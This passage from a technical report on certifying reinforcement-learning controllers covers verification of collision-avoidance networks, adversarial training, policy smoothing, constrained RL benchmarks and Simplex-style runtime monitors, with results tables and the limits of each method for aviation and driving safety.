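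The model of the dynamics may be too narrow. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that neural network versions of both HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS avoid near-collisions throughout an encounter, and then relaxed their assumptions one at a time:

- The horizontal proof assumed exact turn rates and speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. A slight tolerance on the turn rates was enough to break it. After the researchers retrained the networks to give alerts earlier, the proof held with a tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second.
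- With both aircraft at the same speed, they could not prove the horizontal system safe.
- The vertical proof held when accelerations differed from the assumed values by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not by 6.
- When pilots could take up to three seconds to respond, the vertical system kept reversing its advice and near-collisions became possible. Preventing repeated reversals restored the proof.

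Assumptions about sensors matter just as much. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the horizontal system's position measurements to be wrong by up to 5% of the distance, the network analysis took about 100 times longer and the proof failed. In many regions the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, depending on the error, and might alternate between them until the aircraft met.

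A proof of this kind also rules out failure only while its assumptions hold, and it gives no bound on the failure rate when they don't. If pilots respond more slowly than the proof assumes, or sensor errors are larger, in one flight hour out of 1,000, the proof alone cannot support a claimed failure rate below one per 1,000 hours. To show a rate of one per billion hours, the applicant also needs evidence of how often the assumptions fail and what the policy does when they do.

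## Experiments on adversarial training

Verifiers can so far analyse a whole manoeuvre only for systems with a handful of state variables, and only over a few seconds. Adversarial training can handle much larger systems, and researchers have applied it to a simulated humanoid robot with 376 state variables. A developer trains the policy in a simulator against disturbances designed to make it fail, then measures how well it performs under them. The results cover only the disturbances tested and do not prove that the policy can withstand every possible one.

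### Threat models

A threat model specifies what an attacker can change and by how much. The attacker in these experiments is a program. It can represent sabotage, but it can also represent the worst sensor error or gust that a designer wants the policy to survive. Researchers study four main kinds of disturbance:

- Observations: the policy receives a false description of the state, while the true state stays the same. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from a satellite position. An error in the position does not move the car, but it may lead the policy to steer into a wall.
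- Actions: the machine carries out a different command from the one that the policy gave, as a worn actuator might.
- Dynamics: the machine responds differently than it did in the simulator, for example because it is heavier or the road is slippery.
- Other agents: another vehicle or aircraft moves in whatever way causes the most trouble.

In their follow-up paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) warn that "robust" RL often refers to robustness to changed dynamics, a different problem from false observations. Some robustness does transfer between kinds of disturbance, as earlier researchers found when training a robot against an opponent that could push it also helped it cope with changes in mass and friction. But a certifier can't assume such transfer, and most of the experiments below disturb only the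 observations.

### The max-min problem

Let $J(\pi, \nu)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ when a rule $\nu$ disturbs it. Adversarial training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in B_\epsilon} J(\pi, \nu)$$

where $B_\epsilon$ contains every rule that stays within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The inner minimum is the worst that a permitted disturbance can do to a given policy. The outer maximum selects the policy whose worst case is best. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes the solution as an equilibrium, in which neither the policy nor the attacker could do better by changing alone.

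Researchers usually model false observations with the state-adversarial MDP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. It extends the ordinary MDP with a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may substitute for the true state $s$. The policy acts on the observation the attacker picks, $\nu(s)$, but the next state still depends on $s$. In most experiments, $B(s)$ allows every number in the observation to be wrong by up to $\epsilon$.

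Under the usual mathematical conditions, an ordinary MDP has a policy that is best in every state. The researchers proved that a state-adversarial MDP may have no such policy among those that respond only to the current observation. Training may then have to produce worse results in some states to get better ones in others, and the max-min formula does not show which states get the worse results.

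They also proved a limit on the damage. If $D$ is the largest change that a permitted disturbance can make to the policy's action probabilities (formally, the total variation distance) and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step, then the attacker can reduce the value of any state by at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D$$

This result gives developers a reason to penalise a policy during training if its actions change sharply when its observations change slightly, but the limit is too loose to support a safety figure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $D$ is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}$, whereas no two discounted returns can differ by more than $200\,R_{\max}$. The limit is therefore informative only if $D$ is below about 1%.

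### The training loop

If the policy is frozen, finding its worst attacker is itself an RL problem. The attacker's action is the false observation, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. Any RL algorithm can train such an attacker, which does not need access to the policy's weights. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used this fact to train a policy and an attacker in turn:

1. Start with an untrained network for the policy and another for the attacker.
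2. Hold the attacker fixed, run the policy on the false observations, and record its actions and rewards.
3. Update the policy so that it earns more.
4. Hold the policy fixed and run the pair again, this time recording the false observations and the reversed rewards.
5. Update the attacker so that the policy earns less. The software cuts back any disturbance that exceeds the budget.
6. Return to step 2.

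This loop takes about twice as many training steps as ordinary RL. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced an attacker that needs less computation. It learns which of the agent's actions would do the most harm, and a separate calculation then looks for a false observation that would make the agent take that action. Training against this attacker gave more robust policies when training time was short.

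The 2021 experiments also showed that a policy can be vulnerable even without a neural network. In a small grid world, the researchers calculated exactly the policy that is best when observations are undisturbed. An attacker that could shift the observed position by one square repeatedly drove this policy into traps. A policy with memory nearly eliminated the problem because it could compare each reading with its past readings and actions.

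### Disturbances that compound

A controller's mistakes carry over into later situations, so the effects of small disturbances can add up. A false reading that adds one degree a second to a turn hardly matters for one second, but after half a minute the aircraft is 30 degrees off course.

It is hard to choose how strong the disturbances in training should be, because an agent can handle stronger ones in some situations than in others. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. The agent can recover from strong disturbances in open ground, but the same disturbances make crossing the bridge almost impossible. If it fails every time, it can no longer learn from its rewards how to improve, but if the disturbances are weak enough for the bridge, it learns little elsewhere.

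Their method adjusts the strength to the situation. At every step, the attack must leave the agent able to achieve at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{nominal}} - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

where $Q_{\text{nominal}}$ is the best return available without an attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best available under the strongest attack, and $\alpha$ is a fraction that the developer sets. If these returns are 100 and 20 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, a return of at least 68 must stay within reach. In practice a second network estimates these values, so the guarantee is approximate.

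The researchers tested the method on HalfCheetah, a standard simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running. They started from a trained policy, trained it further under attack with three random seeds, and tested it against attacks of many strengths. Policies trained against one fixed strength were robust mainly at that strength. Training at random strengths gave broader protection, and the new method with $\alpha = 0.6$ did better still, both with and without an attack. The experiments covered only attacks that give the policy false observations.

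Weakening the attack at critical moments is sensible in training but would be wrong in a certification test, because a gust does not weaken when an aircraft is close to the ground. The final test has to use attacks as strong as the real hazard, especially where the policy has the least room to recover.

### How researchers score robustness

The most common score is the average return under attack, measured at several attack budgets and often drawn as a curve. Some researchers reduce the curve to one number by averaging across the budgets. Others report the worst-case return, the lowest average return that any of their attackers produced. A compromise is the conditional value at risk, here the average return over a chosen share of the strongest attackers, such as the strongest 5%.

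None of these scores measures safety directly. If a walking robot's return falls from 5,000 to 3,000, the robot may have walked more slowly or fallen over partway. A certifier would rather know the number of safety violations, such as collisions or departures from a permitted area. Robustness software can count these, but papers in this literature nearly always report returns as their main results.

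All of these scores are measurements, so a stronger attacker might produce lower ones. A certified bound is a level that no attacker within the budget can push the expected result below. One kind, from bound propagation, can show what proportion of a policy's actions would stay the same under any permitted disturbance. Another kind, from adding random noise, covers the whole episode.

### Results with stronger attackers

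Early attempts copied a method from image classification and trained policies on observations altered by a simple attack. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The ordinary policy's return was about 3,170 without an attack and 730 under the strongest attack. A policy attacked during half of its training steps had a return of only 174, even with no attack in testing. Penalizing sudden changes in action worked much better, with a return of about 3,700 without an attack and 1,220 under the strongest one.

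The attackers' weakness then became clear. The table gives the average returns of an ordinary HalfCheetah policy in the 2021 experiments, all with a budget of 0.15.

| Attack | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 7,117 |
| Random noise | 5,486 |
| Simple gradient attack | 5,761 |
| Strongest earlier attack | 489 |
| Learned attacker | −660 |

The simple gradient attack uses the policy's value estimates to find a harmful change to each observation. A tester who tried only this attack and random noise would have concluded that the policy kept more than three-quarters of its performance, but the learned attacker made the robot run backwards.

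Even a learned attacker can be too weak if its training is badly tuned. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 2,328 attackers against each policy, whereas earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. They compared six training methods and found that the settings that produced the strongest attackers differed between methods. A fixed set of attackers can therefore make a policy look robust because those attackers are better suited to a different policy.

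The study also introduced its own training method. Software calculates the range of actions that permitted disturbances could cause, then reweights the policy's completed runs, giving more weight to those that a worst-case attacker would have made more likely. The weighted average estimates the return under attack without a second network or extra simulation. Because the weights multiply from step to step, they can grow very large or shrink almost to zero, so the researchers use short stretches of each run and increase the disturbance budget gradually.

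The next table shows the average returns for three simulated robots. In each cell, the first number is the return without an attack and the second is the lowest that any attacker caused.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for changes in action | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Training on a worst-case loss | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
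| Alternating with a learned attacker | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| Alternating with the cheaper attacker | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| Separate network for worst-case value | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Adversarial importance sampling | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

The new method has the highest worst-case return on all three robots, although its lead on HalfCheetah is small compared with the variation between runs. It also has the lowest undisturbed return on Hopper and the second lowest on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, one other method has both the highest undisturbed return and the lowest worst-case return, so choosing a policy by ordinary test results would have selected the least robust one.

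Zhang and colleagues proposed alternating training in 2021. For HalfCheetah, they reported an undisturbed return of 5,417 and a worst-case return of 2,170. In the 2026 study, the undisturbed return was almost the same, but the worst-case return was 343. Andam and colleagues retrained the policies in a newer version of the simulator, so the attackers may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a certifier should expect any worst-case score to fall as attackers improve.

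The choice of score also affects which method does better. On Walker2d, importance sampling does better than the penalty for changes in action when the score is averaged over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, and worse when the average covers more of them. The study recommends focusing on the worst cases if rare failures are unacceptable.

### Certified bounds from smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to bound the result of a whole episode. Their software adds random noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every observation before the policy receives it. A disturbance much smaller than this noise is hard to distinguish from it, so it can change the probabilities of the possible results only slightly. If an unattacked episode succeeds with probability $p$, then under attack

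$$P(\text{success}) \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The budget $B$ covers the entire episode. It is the square root of the sum of the squared disturbances, and the attacker can save it for the moments that matter most.

Suppose a policy succeeds 99% of the time with the noise. The formula guarantees that it succeeds at least 91% of the time against a budget of $\sigma$, 63% against $2\sigma$ and 25% against $3\sigma$. More noise raises the guarantee for a given budget and $p$, but it also makes the task harder and so reduces $p$.

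"Success" can be any yes-or-no result of an episode, such as avoiding a collision, so the bound is more useful to a certifier than a score based on return. In tests with 10,000 episodes per setting, the bounds for Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and one round of the video game Pong were better than the performance of unprotected policies under an actual attack. The 2023 paper *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* extends the approach to disturbed actions.

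The guarantees are still far weaker than aviation needs. If 10,000 episodes pass without a failure, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.9997. With a budget equal to $\sigma$, the guarantee then allows about one failure in 130 episodes. Even if the true failure rate without an attack were one in a billion, the guarantee would allow about one in 3.5 million under attack.

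Long operations weaken the guarantee further, because a steady error uses up the budget in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. Over a ten-minute flight with 6,000 decisions, the budget would cover a constant error only 1/77 as large as an error at a single step. Kumar and colleagues found that their guarantees did not extend well to a full game of Pong. They also proved that the formula can't be improved without further assumptions about the task.

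In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) improved the policies instead of the formula. Their training widens the gap between the scores of the best and second-best actions, so it takes a larger disturbance to reverse their ranking. On one version of Cartpole, this doubled the guaranteed return for some budgets. It also raised the guarantees on Highway, a simplified driving task in which the policy observes the positions and speeds of nearby cars. Guaranteed returns still fell quickly as the budget grew.

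The guarantee also has a regulatory drawback. It applies only if the random noise stays on in service, so even a frozen policy would not be "locked" in the FDA's sense.

### Filters added after training

Some developers try to protect a finished policy by filtering its observations. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested such filters on a lunar lander and a simplified highway driving task. They left adversarial training for future work. They trained six policies with standard RL algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) and combined them with different attacks and filters in 192 configurations. Each configuration ran for 600 episodes across five budgets, for a total of 115,200 episodes.

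The main score averages a policy's return over the budgets and divides it by the same policy's return with no attack or filter, so 1.0 means no loss. The table shows some results under a gradient attack that refines each disturbance over ten steps.

| Policy | No filter | Moving average | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DQN | 0.848 | 0.871 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| Lander, SAC | 0.590 | 0.752 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
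| Highway, DQN | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

The clipping filter and the detector did far more harm on the lander than the attack did. The detector replaces a suspicious observation with the last one it considered clean, so a false alarm leaves the policy acting on old data. The moving average of the last three observations helped the lander but nearly halved the score of the SAC driving policy, which the attack had not harmed, although Mohan and colleagues describe it as consistently strong. An applicant who adds a filter has changed the controller and needs to repeat the ordinary tests as well as the attacks.

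High scores can also be misleading. The PPO lander scored 1.428 under the same attack with no filter, because it was barely better than random and the disturbances happened to help it. The PPO driving policy scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every filter. It may be perfectly robust, or it may ignore its observations, which would produce the same score.

### From a score to a certification claim

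Suppose an applicant reports that a policy kept 86% of its return under attack with a budget of 0.15, as the best HalfCheetah policy did in the 2026 study. A certifier would first ask which attackers the applicant tried and how carefully the applicant tuned them to this policy, because a good score shows only that the applicant found no more damaging attack. A failure under attack is conclusive, at least for the simulated system, since the tester can replay it.

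The budget may not correspond to any physical hazard. In the robot experiments, researchers rescale the measurements before applying the budget, so 0.15 is not a distance or a speed. If an aircraft developer did the same, with one unit representing 1,000 feet of altitude or 20 knots of airspeed, a budget of 0.15 would allow errors of 150 feet and 3 knots. The altitude error may be larger than a working altimeter would produce, while the airspeed error is far smaller than the error from a blocked airspeed probe. Real faults also have patterns. A sensor may freeze, drift slowly or fail with its neighbours, whereas the attacker in these experiments can choose a new error for every reading at every step.

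Robust training may also reduce performance in normal conditions, which make up nearly all of a system's service life. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that this loss is avoidable. They proved that the policy that performs best without disturbances is also the most robust, provided that no permitted disturbance changes which action is best. They argue that states violating this condition are extremely rare in complex tasks. On this view, the loss comes from imperfect training rather than a conflict between robustness and normal performance.

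However, rare states may be the ones that matter for safety. In the simplified version of ACAS X, for example, sensor errors could switch the advice between strong left and right turns during an encounter.

The tests are still worth running, although these objections limit what a score can establish. The learned attackers exposed failures that random noise had missed, and a developer can correct such failures before anyone flies the system. EASA expects evidence that a trained model is robust to noise and adverse conditions, and the FAA asks how sensitive a model is to changes in its inputs. Attack results can provide evidence on both points if the applicant states the threat model and does not present the results as a failure rate.

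### Turning a budget into a requirement

Zhang and colleagues' set $B(s)$ is a good starting point because a developer can define it by real sensor errors instead of a single $\epsilon$. If satellite navigation is accurate to 0.124 nautical miles 95% of the time, the developer could set a budget of about 230 metres for position errors. Errors may exceed this up to 5% of the time, or three minutes in every hour, so robustness within the budget would not be enough for a critical function. If errors in one direction followed a normal distribution, the budget would need to be about three times larger to cover all but one reading in a billion. But the rarest errors tend to come from faults, which a normal distribution describes badly.

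A requirement based on the hazard might say that the aircraft must stay inside its permitted area despite position errors up to a stated size, lasting up to a stated time and growing no faster than a stated rate. To justify it, an applicant would need:

- a hazard assessment that identifies which errors could contribute to an accident
- records from the actual sensors of how large errors become, how long they last and which ones occur together
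- an estimate of how often errors exceed the budget
- counts of safety violations under attack, not only returns
- tests on the real machine, with deliberately false readings under safe conditions, to check that the simulator predicts its response

The driving and robot tasks above are too simple to provide this evidence for a road vehicle or an aircraft, but the same methods would work in a validated simulator. Testers should also try errors larger than the budget, because a monitor or a pilot may have time to react to an unexpectedly large error if performance declines gradually, but not if the policy fails abruptly just outside its budget.

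## Experiments on training with safety constraints

Most experiments on adversarial training report returns, which do not measure safety directly. In constrained RL, the developer scores harm separately, such as 1 for each collision, and sets a limit on this score, called the cost.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained MDP is an ordinary MDP with a cost function and a limit $d$. The problem to solve is

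$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards and $J_c$ is the same sum for costs. Benchmarks usually report the undiscounted total cost of an episode, so late collisions count in full.

A limit is easier to choose than a penalty. The designer of the can-collecting robot needed the transition probabilities to work out that the penalty had to be above 9. With a constraint, the designer can set a limit of three flat batteries per 100 steps and let training find the penalty. The cost function can still omit a hazard, just as a reward function can.

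### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to solve the problem puts a price $\lambda$ on cost, called the Lagrange multiplier, and works with

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, training adjusts the policy to raise $L$ and the price to lower it:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average reward and cost.
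2. Update the policy with an ordinary RL algorithm, using reward minus $\lambda$ times cost as the score.
3. Update the price to $\max(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(J_c - d))$, where $\alpha$ sets the step size. The price rises while cost exceeds the limit and falls when cost is below it.
4. Return to step 1.

Suppose that the can-collecting robot's reward no longer includes a penalty for a flat battery, and that the battery may instead run flat at most 0.03 times per step on average. If the robot never recharges, it earns 2.75 points per step and runs flat 0.083 times per step. If it always recharges when low, it earns 2 points per step and never runs flat. Let $\alpha$ be 10, and suppose that training finds the best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier starts at zero, rises by about 0.53 per update and passes 9 at the 17th. The robot then starts recharging, so the multiplier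 falls below 9 and the robot stops recharging again. Of the policies that training produces from then on, a little over a third run flat nearly three times as often as the limit allows, and the rest never do. The average over these policies meets the limit, but the developer can deploy only one of them.

The best policy under this limit is randomized. On a low battery, it searches 58% of the time and recharges otherwise. If the developer made it always take its most probable action, to meet the FDA's definition of a locked model, it would always search and break the limit.

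Real training changes the policy more gradually but oscillates for a similar reason. The penalty weight is a running total of past excesses, so it keeps rising until the excess has gone. Control engineers call this an integral controller, which reacts late and overshoots. A variant called PID-Lagrangian also responds to the current excess and its trend. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that goes further by estimating disturbances during training and tightening the limit gradually.

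### Constrained policy optimisation

The Lagrangian method keeps a policy within its safety constraints only once training has converged. According to *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), it does not guarantee that the policies produced during training meet those constraints. This matters if training continues on a real machine or if the developer stops training early.

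*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, the first general-purpose method guaranteed to nearly meet its constraints at every update. CPO considers only policies close to the current one, for which the latest data still give good estimates. Among those that meet the constraints, it picks the policy with the highest predicted reward. If none does, it takes a recovery step that only reduces the constraint violation.

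The guarantee holds for an idealised update. In practice, the algorithm uses linear approximations of the reward and cost, estimated from samples, so *Constrained Policy Optimization* describes the result as "approximately satisfying constraints".

### Averages, tails and single states

A policy meets a limit of 0.01 collisions per trip if it crashes once in every hundred trips, or if it has ten collisions on one trip in a thousand. Other kinds of constraint treat such cases differently.

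Suppose that cost is the number of seconds a car spends too close to another vehicle. Under one policy, 99 of every 100 trips have a cost of zero and one has a cost of 100. The table shows whether this policy meets each of six constraints.

| Constraint | What it limits | Result for this policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average cost per trip | 1 second |
| Value at risk, 95% | Cost that 95% of trips do not exceed | 0 seconds |
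| Conditional value at risk, 5% | Average cost of the worst 5% of trips | 20 seconds |
| Probability | Chance of any unsafe moment during a trip | 1% |
| Almost-sure budget | Total cost on every trip | Fails any budget below 100 seconds |
| Every state | Any unsafe moment at all | Fails |

Value at risk does not reflect the bad trip at all, because such trips happen less than 5% of the time. The probability constraint is closest to how aviation states its requirements. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as staying in a safe set over the whole operation with probability at least $1-\delta$. A low enough limit on expected cost can guarantee this, because the chance of at least one collision is never greater than the average number of collisions. A limit of 25, the usual figure in benchmarks, is too high to bound that chance.

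*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers the almost-sure budget, which a run must stay within with probability 1. *Saute RL* (2022) aims to meet this constraint by adding the remaining budget to the policy's observations. *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that research has focused more on expected cost than on tail risk.

A stricter constraint does not solve the problem of rare events. If no collision happens during training, as in many of the runs at the junction, the measured risk is zero and the weight on the safety penalty never rises, whichever constraint the developer chose.

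### Results on Safety-Gymnasium

Most of the evidence comes from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks that extends OpenAI's earlier Safety Gym. Robots shaped like points, cars, dogs or ants drive to goals, push boxes or press buttons, and incur costs for entering hazardous areas or hitting objects. In another group of tasks, walking robots earn reward for speed and incur costs for exceeding a speed limit. The usual cost limit is 25 per episode. If each step over the speed limit incurs a cost of 1 and an episode has 1,000 steps, the robot may speed for up to 2.5% of the episode.

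*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared eight constrained methods with PPO, the standard algorithm that the Bluebird agent also uses. Ordinary PPO exceeded the cost limit on all 20 navigation tasks, by a factor of up to 33. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian) exceeded it on six and CPO on twelve. Some of the successes were of little use. On one button-pressing task, PPO-Lagrangian stayed below half the limit but earned only 1% of ordinary PPO's reward.

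Ji and colleagues also report that every constrained method kept its average cost within the limit on the speed tasks, but for three methods this is true only of the average over all six tasks. PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS exceeded the limit on the swimming task, by 11% and 30% respectively. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on two tasks, and its cost on the humanoid task was 2.4 times the limit.

Final averages also don't show how often a policy exceeded the cost limit during training. Zhang and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit 68% of the time while learning to push a box with a car, and 81% of the time while learning to drive a racing car to a goal. Their own method reduced these figures to 42% and 47%. After training on a swimming task, a PID-Lagrangian policy had an average cost of 22, within the limit of 25, but still exceeded the limit in 28% of cases.

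Researchers still use the benchmark. *SGPC* (2026), for example, tests eight of its tasks with limits of 25, 15 and 5.

### A larger comparison

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a faster successor, *CRAX*, which runs on graphics processors. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, making 24 versions. The researchers trained each method ten times on each version and counted the method as safe if its average cost was below 25.

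| Method | Versions within the limit | Versions with the highest safe reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS (small policy steps, like CPO) | 20 | 6 |
| PPO with PID-Lagrangian | 19 | 1 |
| P3O (penalty that grows during violations) | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO (switches between reward and cost) | 14 | 3 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| PPO with the Sauté method | 6 | 1 |
| Ordinary PPO | 3 | 2 |

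Adjusting the penalty weight on constraint violations during training worked much better than keeping it fixed, which is good evidence for the Lagrangian method. The method that was most often safe rarely earned the most reward. The Sauté method is designed to meet a stricter constraint than the other methods, but it seldom met even their looser one.

On the humanoid speed task, every constrained method whose training the researchers analysed finished within the limit, but all except FOCOPS had exceeded it earlier. P3O's average excess during training was larger than the limit itself. Results were worse when the methods learned from camera images. No method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, and the constrained methods did not reliably stay within the limit on the other three.

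Results also vary from one training run to another. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval around a final score was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses ten runs for its robot tasks but only one for its driving task, the closest to a real application, because driving policies take so long to train.

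### Asking for no violations

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive limit makes no sense if any violation would be catastrophic. They set the limit to zero on harder versions of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and measured the share of episodes with no violations.

When trained to drive a point-shaped robot to goals, PPO-Lagrangian obeyed the safety rule in 47% of episodes. CPO obeyed it in 86%, but its average reward was negative. A third method, proposed in the paper that reports these results, always aims for a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available at each update, which leaves room to improve reward. It earned a positive reward and obeyed the rule in 68% of episodes, which means it still broke the rule in about one episode in three. On an easier task, keeping a hopping robot below a speed limit, violations were so rare that the share of episodes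 without one rounds to 100%.

With a cost limit of zero, the Lagrangian method's multiplier can never decrease, because cost can't fall below the limit. The result therefore depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. Raising the limit to 15 did not help much. On the easier tasks, the methods used up the extra allowance and became less safe without earning much more reward.

### Driving benchmarks

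Driving simulators usually register a cost only when a collision happens, so the policy gets no warning as danger builds. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tried to provide that warning with a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. They added its scores to PPO-Lagrangian in the driving simulator MetaDrive, using dense traffic and a large map. The rate of catastrophic failures fell from 31.6% to 19.4%.

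They found no evidence that the scores predicted collisions, so the reason for the improvement is unclear. Tetteh and Fleming also warn that a low cost per episode can favour cars that make little progress, since a car that stays parked has no collisions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) uses a more informative measure, the share of episodes without a collision, and reports it separately for training and deployment while varying traffic density and driving styles.

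The developer also has to decide which version of the policy to keep. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the best saved version of a Lagrangian policy for a quadrotor broke a hard safety condition 35% of the time, while the version at the end of training broke it 59% of the time. A separate safeguard that overrode unsafe commands prevented all such violations by design.

### Changed conditions

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight constrained methods on a diabetes simulator, where policies recommend insulin doses and meals. For each diabetes type and age group, the researchers trained a policy on one simulated patient and tested it on nine others who responded differently to insulin. The target was to keep a clinical risk index below 5 and blood glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time.

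| Method | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk, training patient | Risk, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |

Seven of the eight methods met both targets on the training patient and missed both on the new patients. The eighth, PCPO, performed poorly on all patients. With PPO-Lagrangian, the new patients spent about 2.4 more hours a day outside the healthy range than the training patient did. Training on a single patient is a harsh test, and a developer could reduce the gap by training on many. But the constraint itself does not protect other patients, because it applies only to those in the simulator.

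A lemma in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the effect of such changes:

$$P(\text{violation}) \le p_0 + L\,\Delta$$

Here $p_0$ is the violation probability under the training conditions, $\Delta$ is the size of the change and $L$ is how sensitive safety is to that change. If $p_0$ were one in a billion, the second term would dominate after almost any noticeable change, and the applicant would need to justify a value for $L$. The lemma also assumes that the system's behaviour and its costs change smoothly with conditions, which may not hold if a tyre suddenly loses its grip.

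### Assumptions behind the guarantees

Several constrained methods come with proofs that training reaches a safe policy. The proofs rely on assumptions that often fail when the policy is a neural network:

- **A finite number of states.** Wagner and colleagues prove that their ideal update converges to the lowest achievable cost in a finite MDP. Speeds, positions and glucose levels are continuous.
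- **Exact gradients.** A gradient is the direction in which to adjust the weights. Training estimates it from a limited number of episodes, and the estimate is especially noisy when violations are rare.
- **The best policy at each step.** The ideal updates search all nearby policies, whereas training a network makes small local adjustments and may settle on a policy that is neither safe nor close to optimal.
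- **Unlimited training.** A proof about the limit of an infinite sequence does not cover the policy at the moment when training stops. Even in theory, the average of many policies may converge while the latest one keeps oscillating, as with the can-collecting robot. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) belongs to the work on this problem.

### What a certifier could use

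EASA's learning assurance process requires applicants to justify their choice of algorithm, and an applicant could cite these experiments as evidence about training methods. The applicant could reasonably argue that an adjustable penalty controls safety violations better than a fixed one.

Benchmark results are not yet evidence about the applicant's policy in its operational design domain. A benchmark score averages over several trained policies, and the aircraft or car will carry only one. The applicant would have to freeze that policy and test it under conditions drawn from the declared domain, on episodes that were not used to choose it. It should report the number of hazardous events, because an average cost can hide them. Tomilin and colleagues use 128 episodes for each evaluation. Even if a policy had no violations in that many episodes, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence only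 that it would have violations in less than about 2.3% of episodes.

These benchmarks set the cost limit at 25 by convention. A certifier would expect the limit to be derived from the hazard assessment, and the cost function to count the events in that assessment.

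## Runtime monitors and their flight tests

Constrained training makes policies break their limits less often, but still too often for safety-critical use. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a policy's commands in operation and alters or replaces unsafe ones. If the monitor is simple enough, engineers can design, review and test it under existing standards, which they can't do for the policy. Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance.

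### The Simplex design and ASTM F3269

Many of these systems follow Simplex, a design that Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but has no safety proof, with a simple backup controller that engineers understand thoroughly. A decision module lets the complex controller act only while the backup could still recover from the result.

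The module therefore has to switch well before the system reaches a limit. The car in the earlier barrier certificate example, heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, needs 40 metres to stop. If the module checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the switching threshold must be at least 42 metres from the wall.

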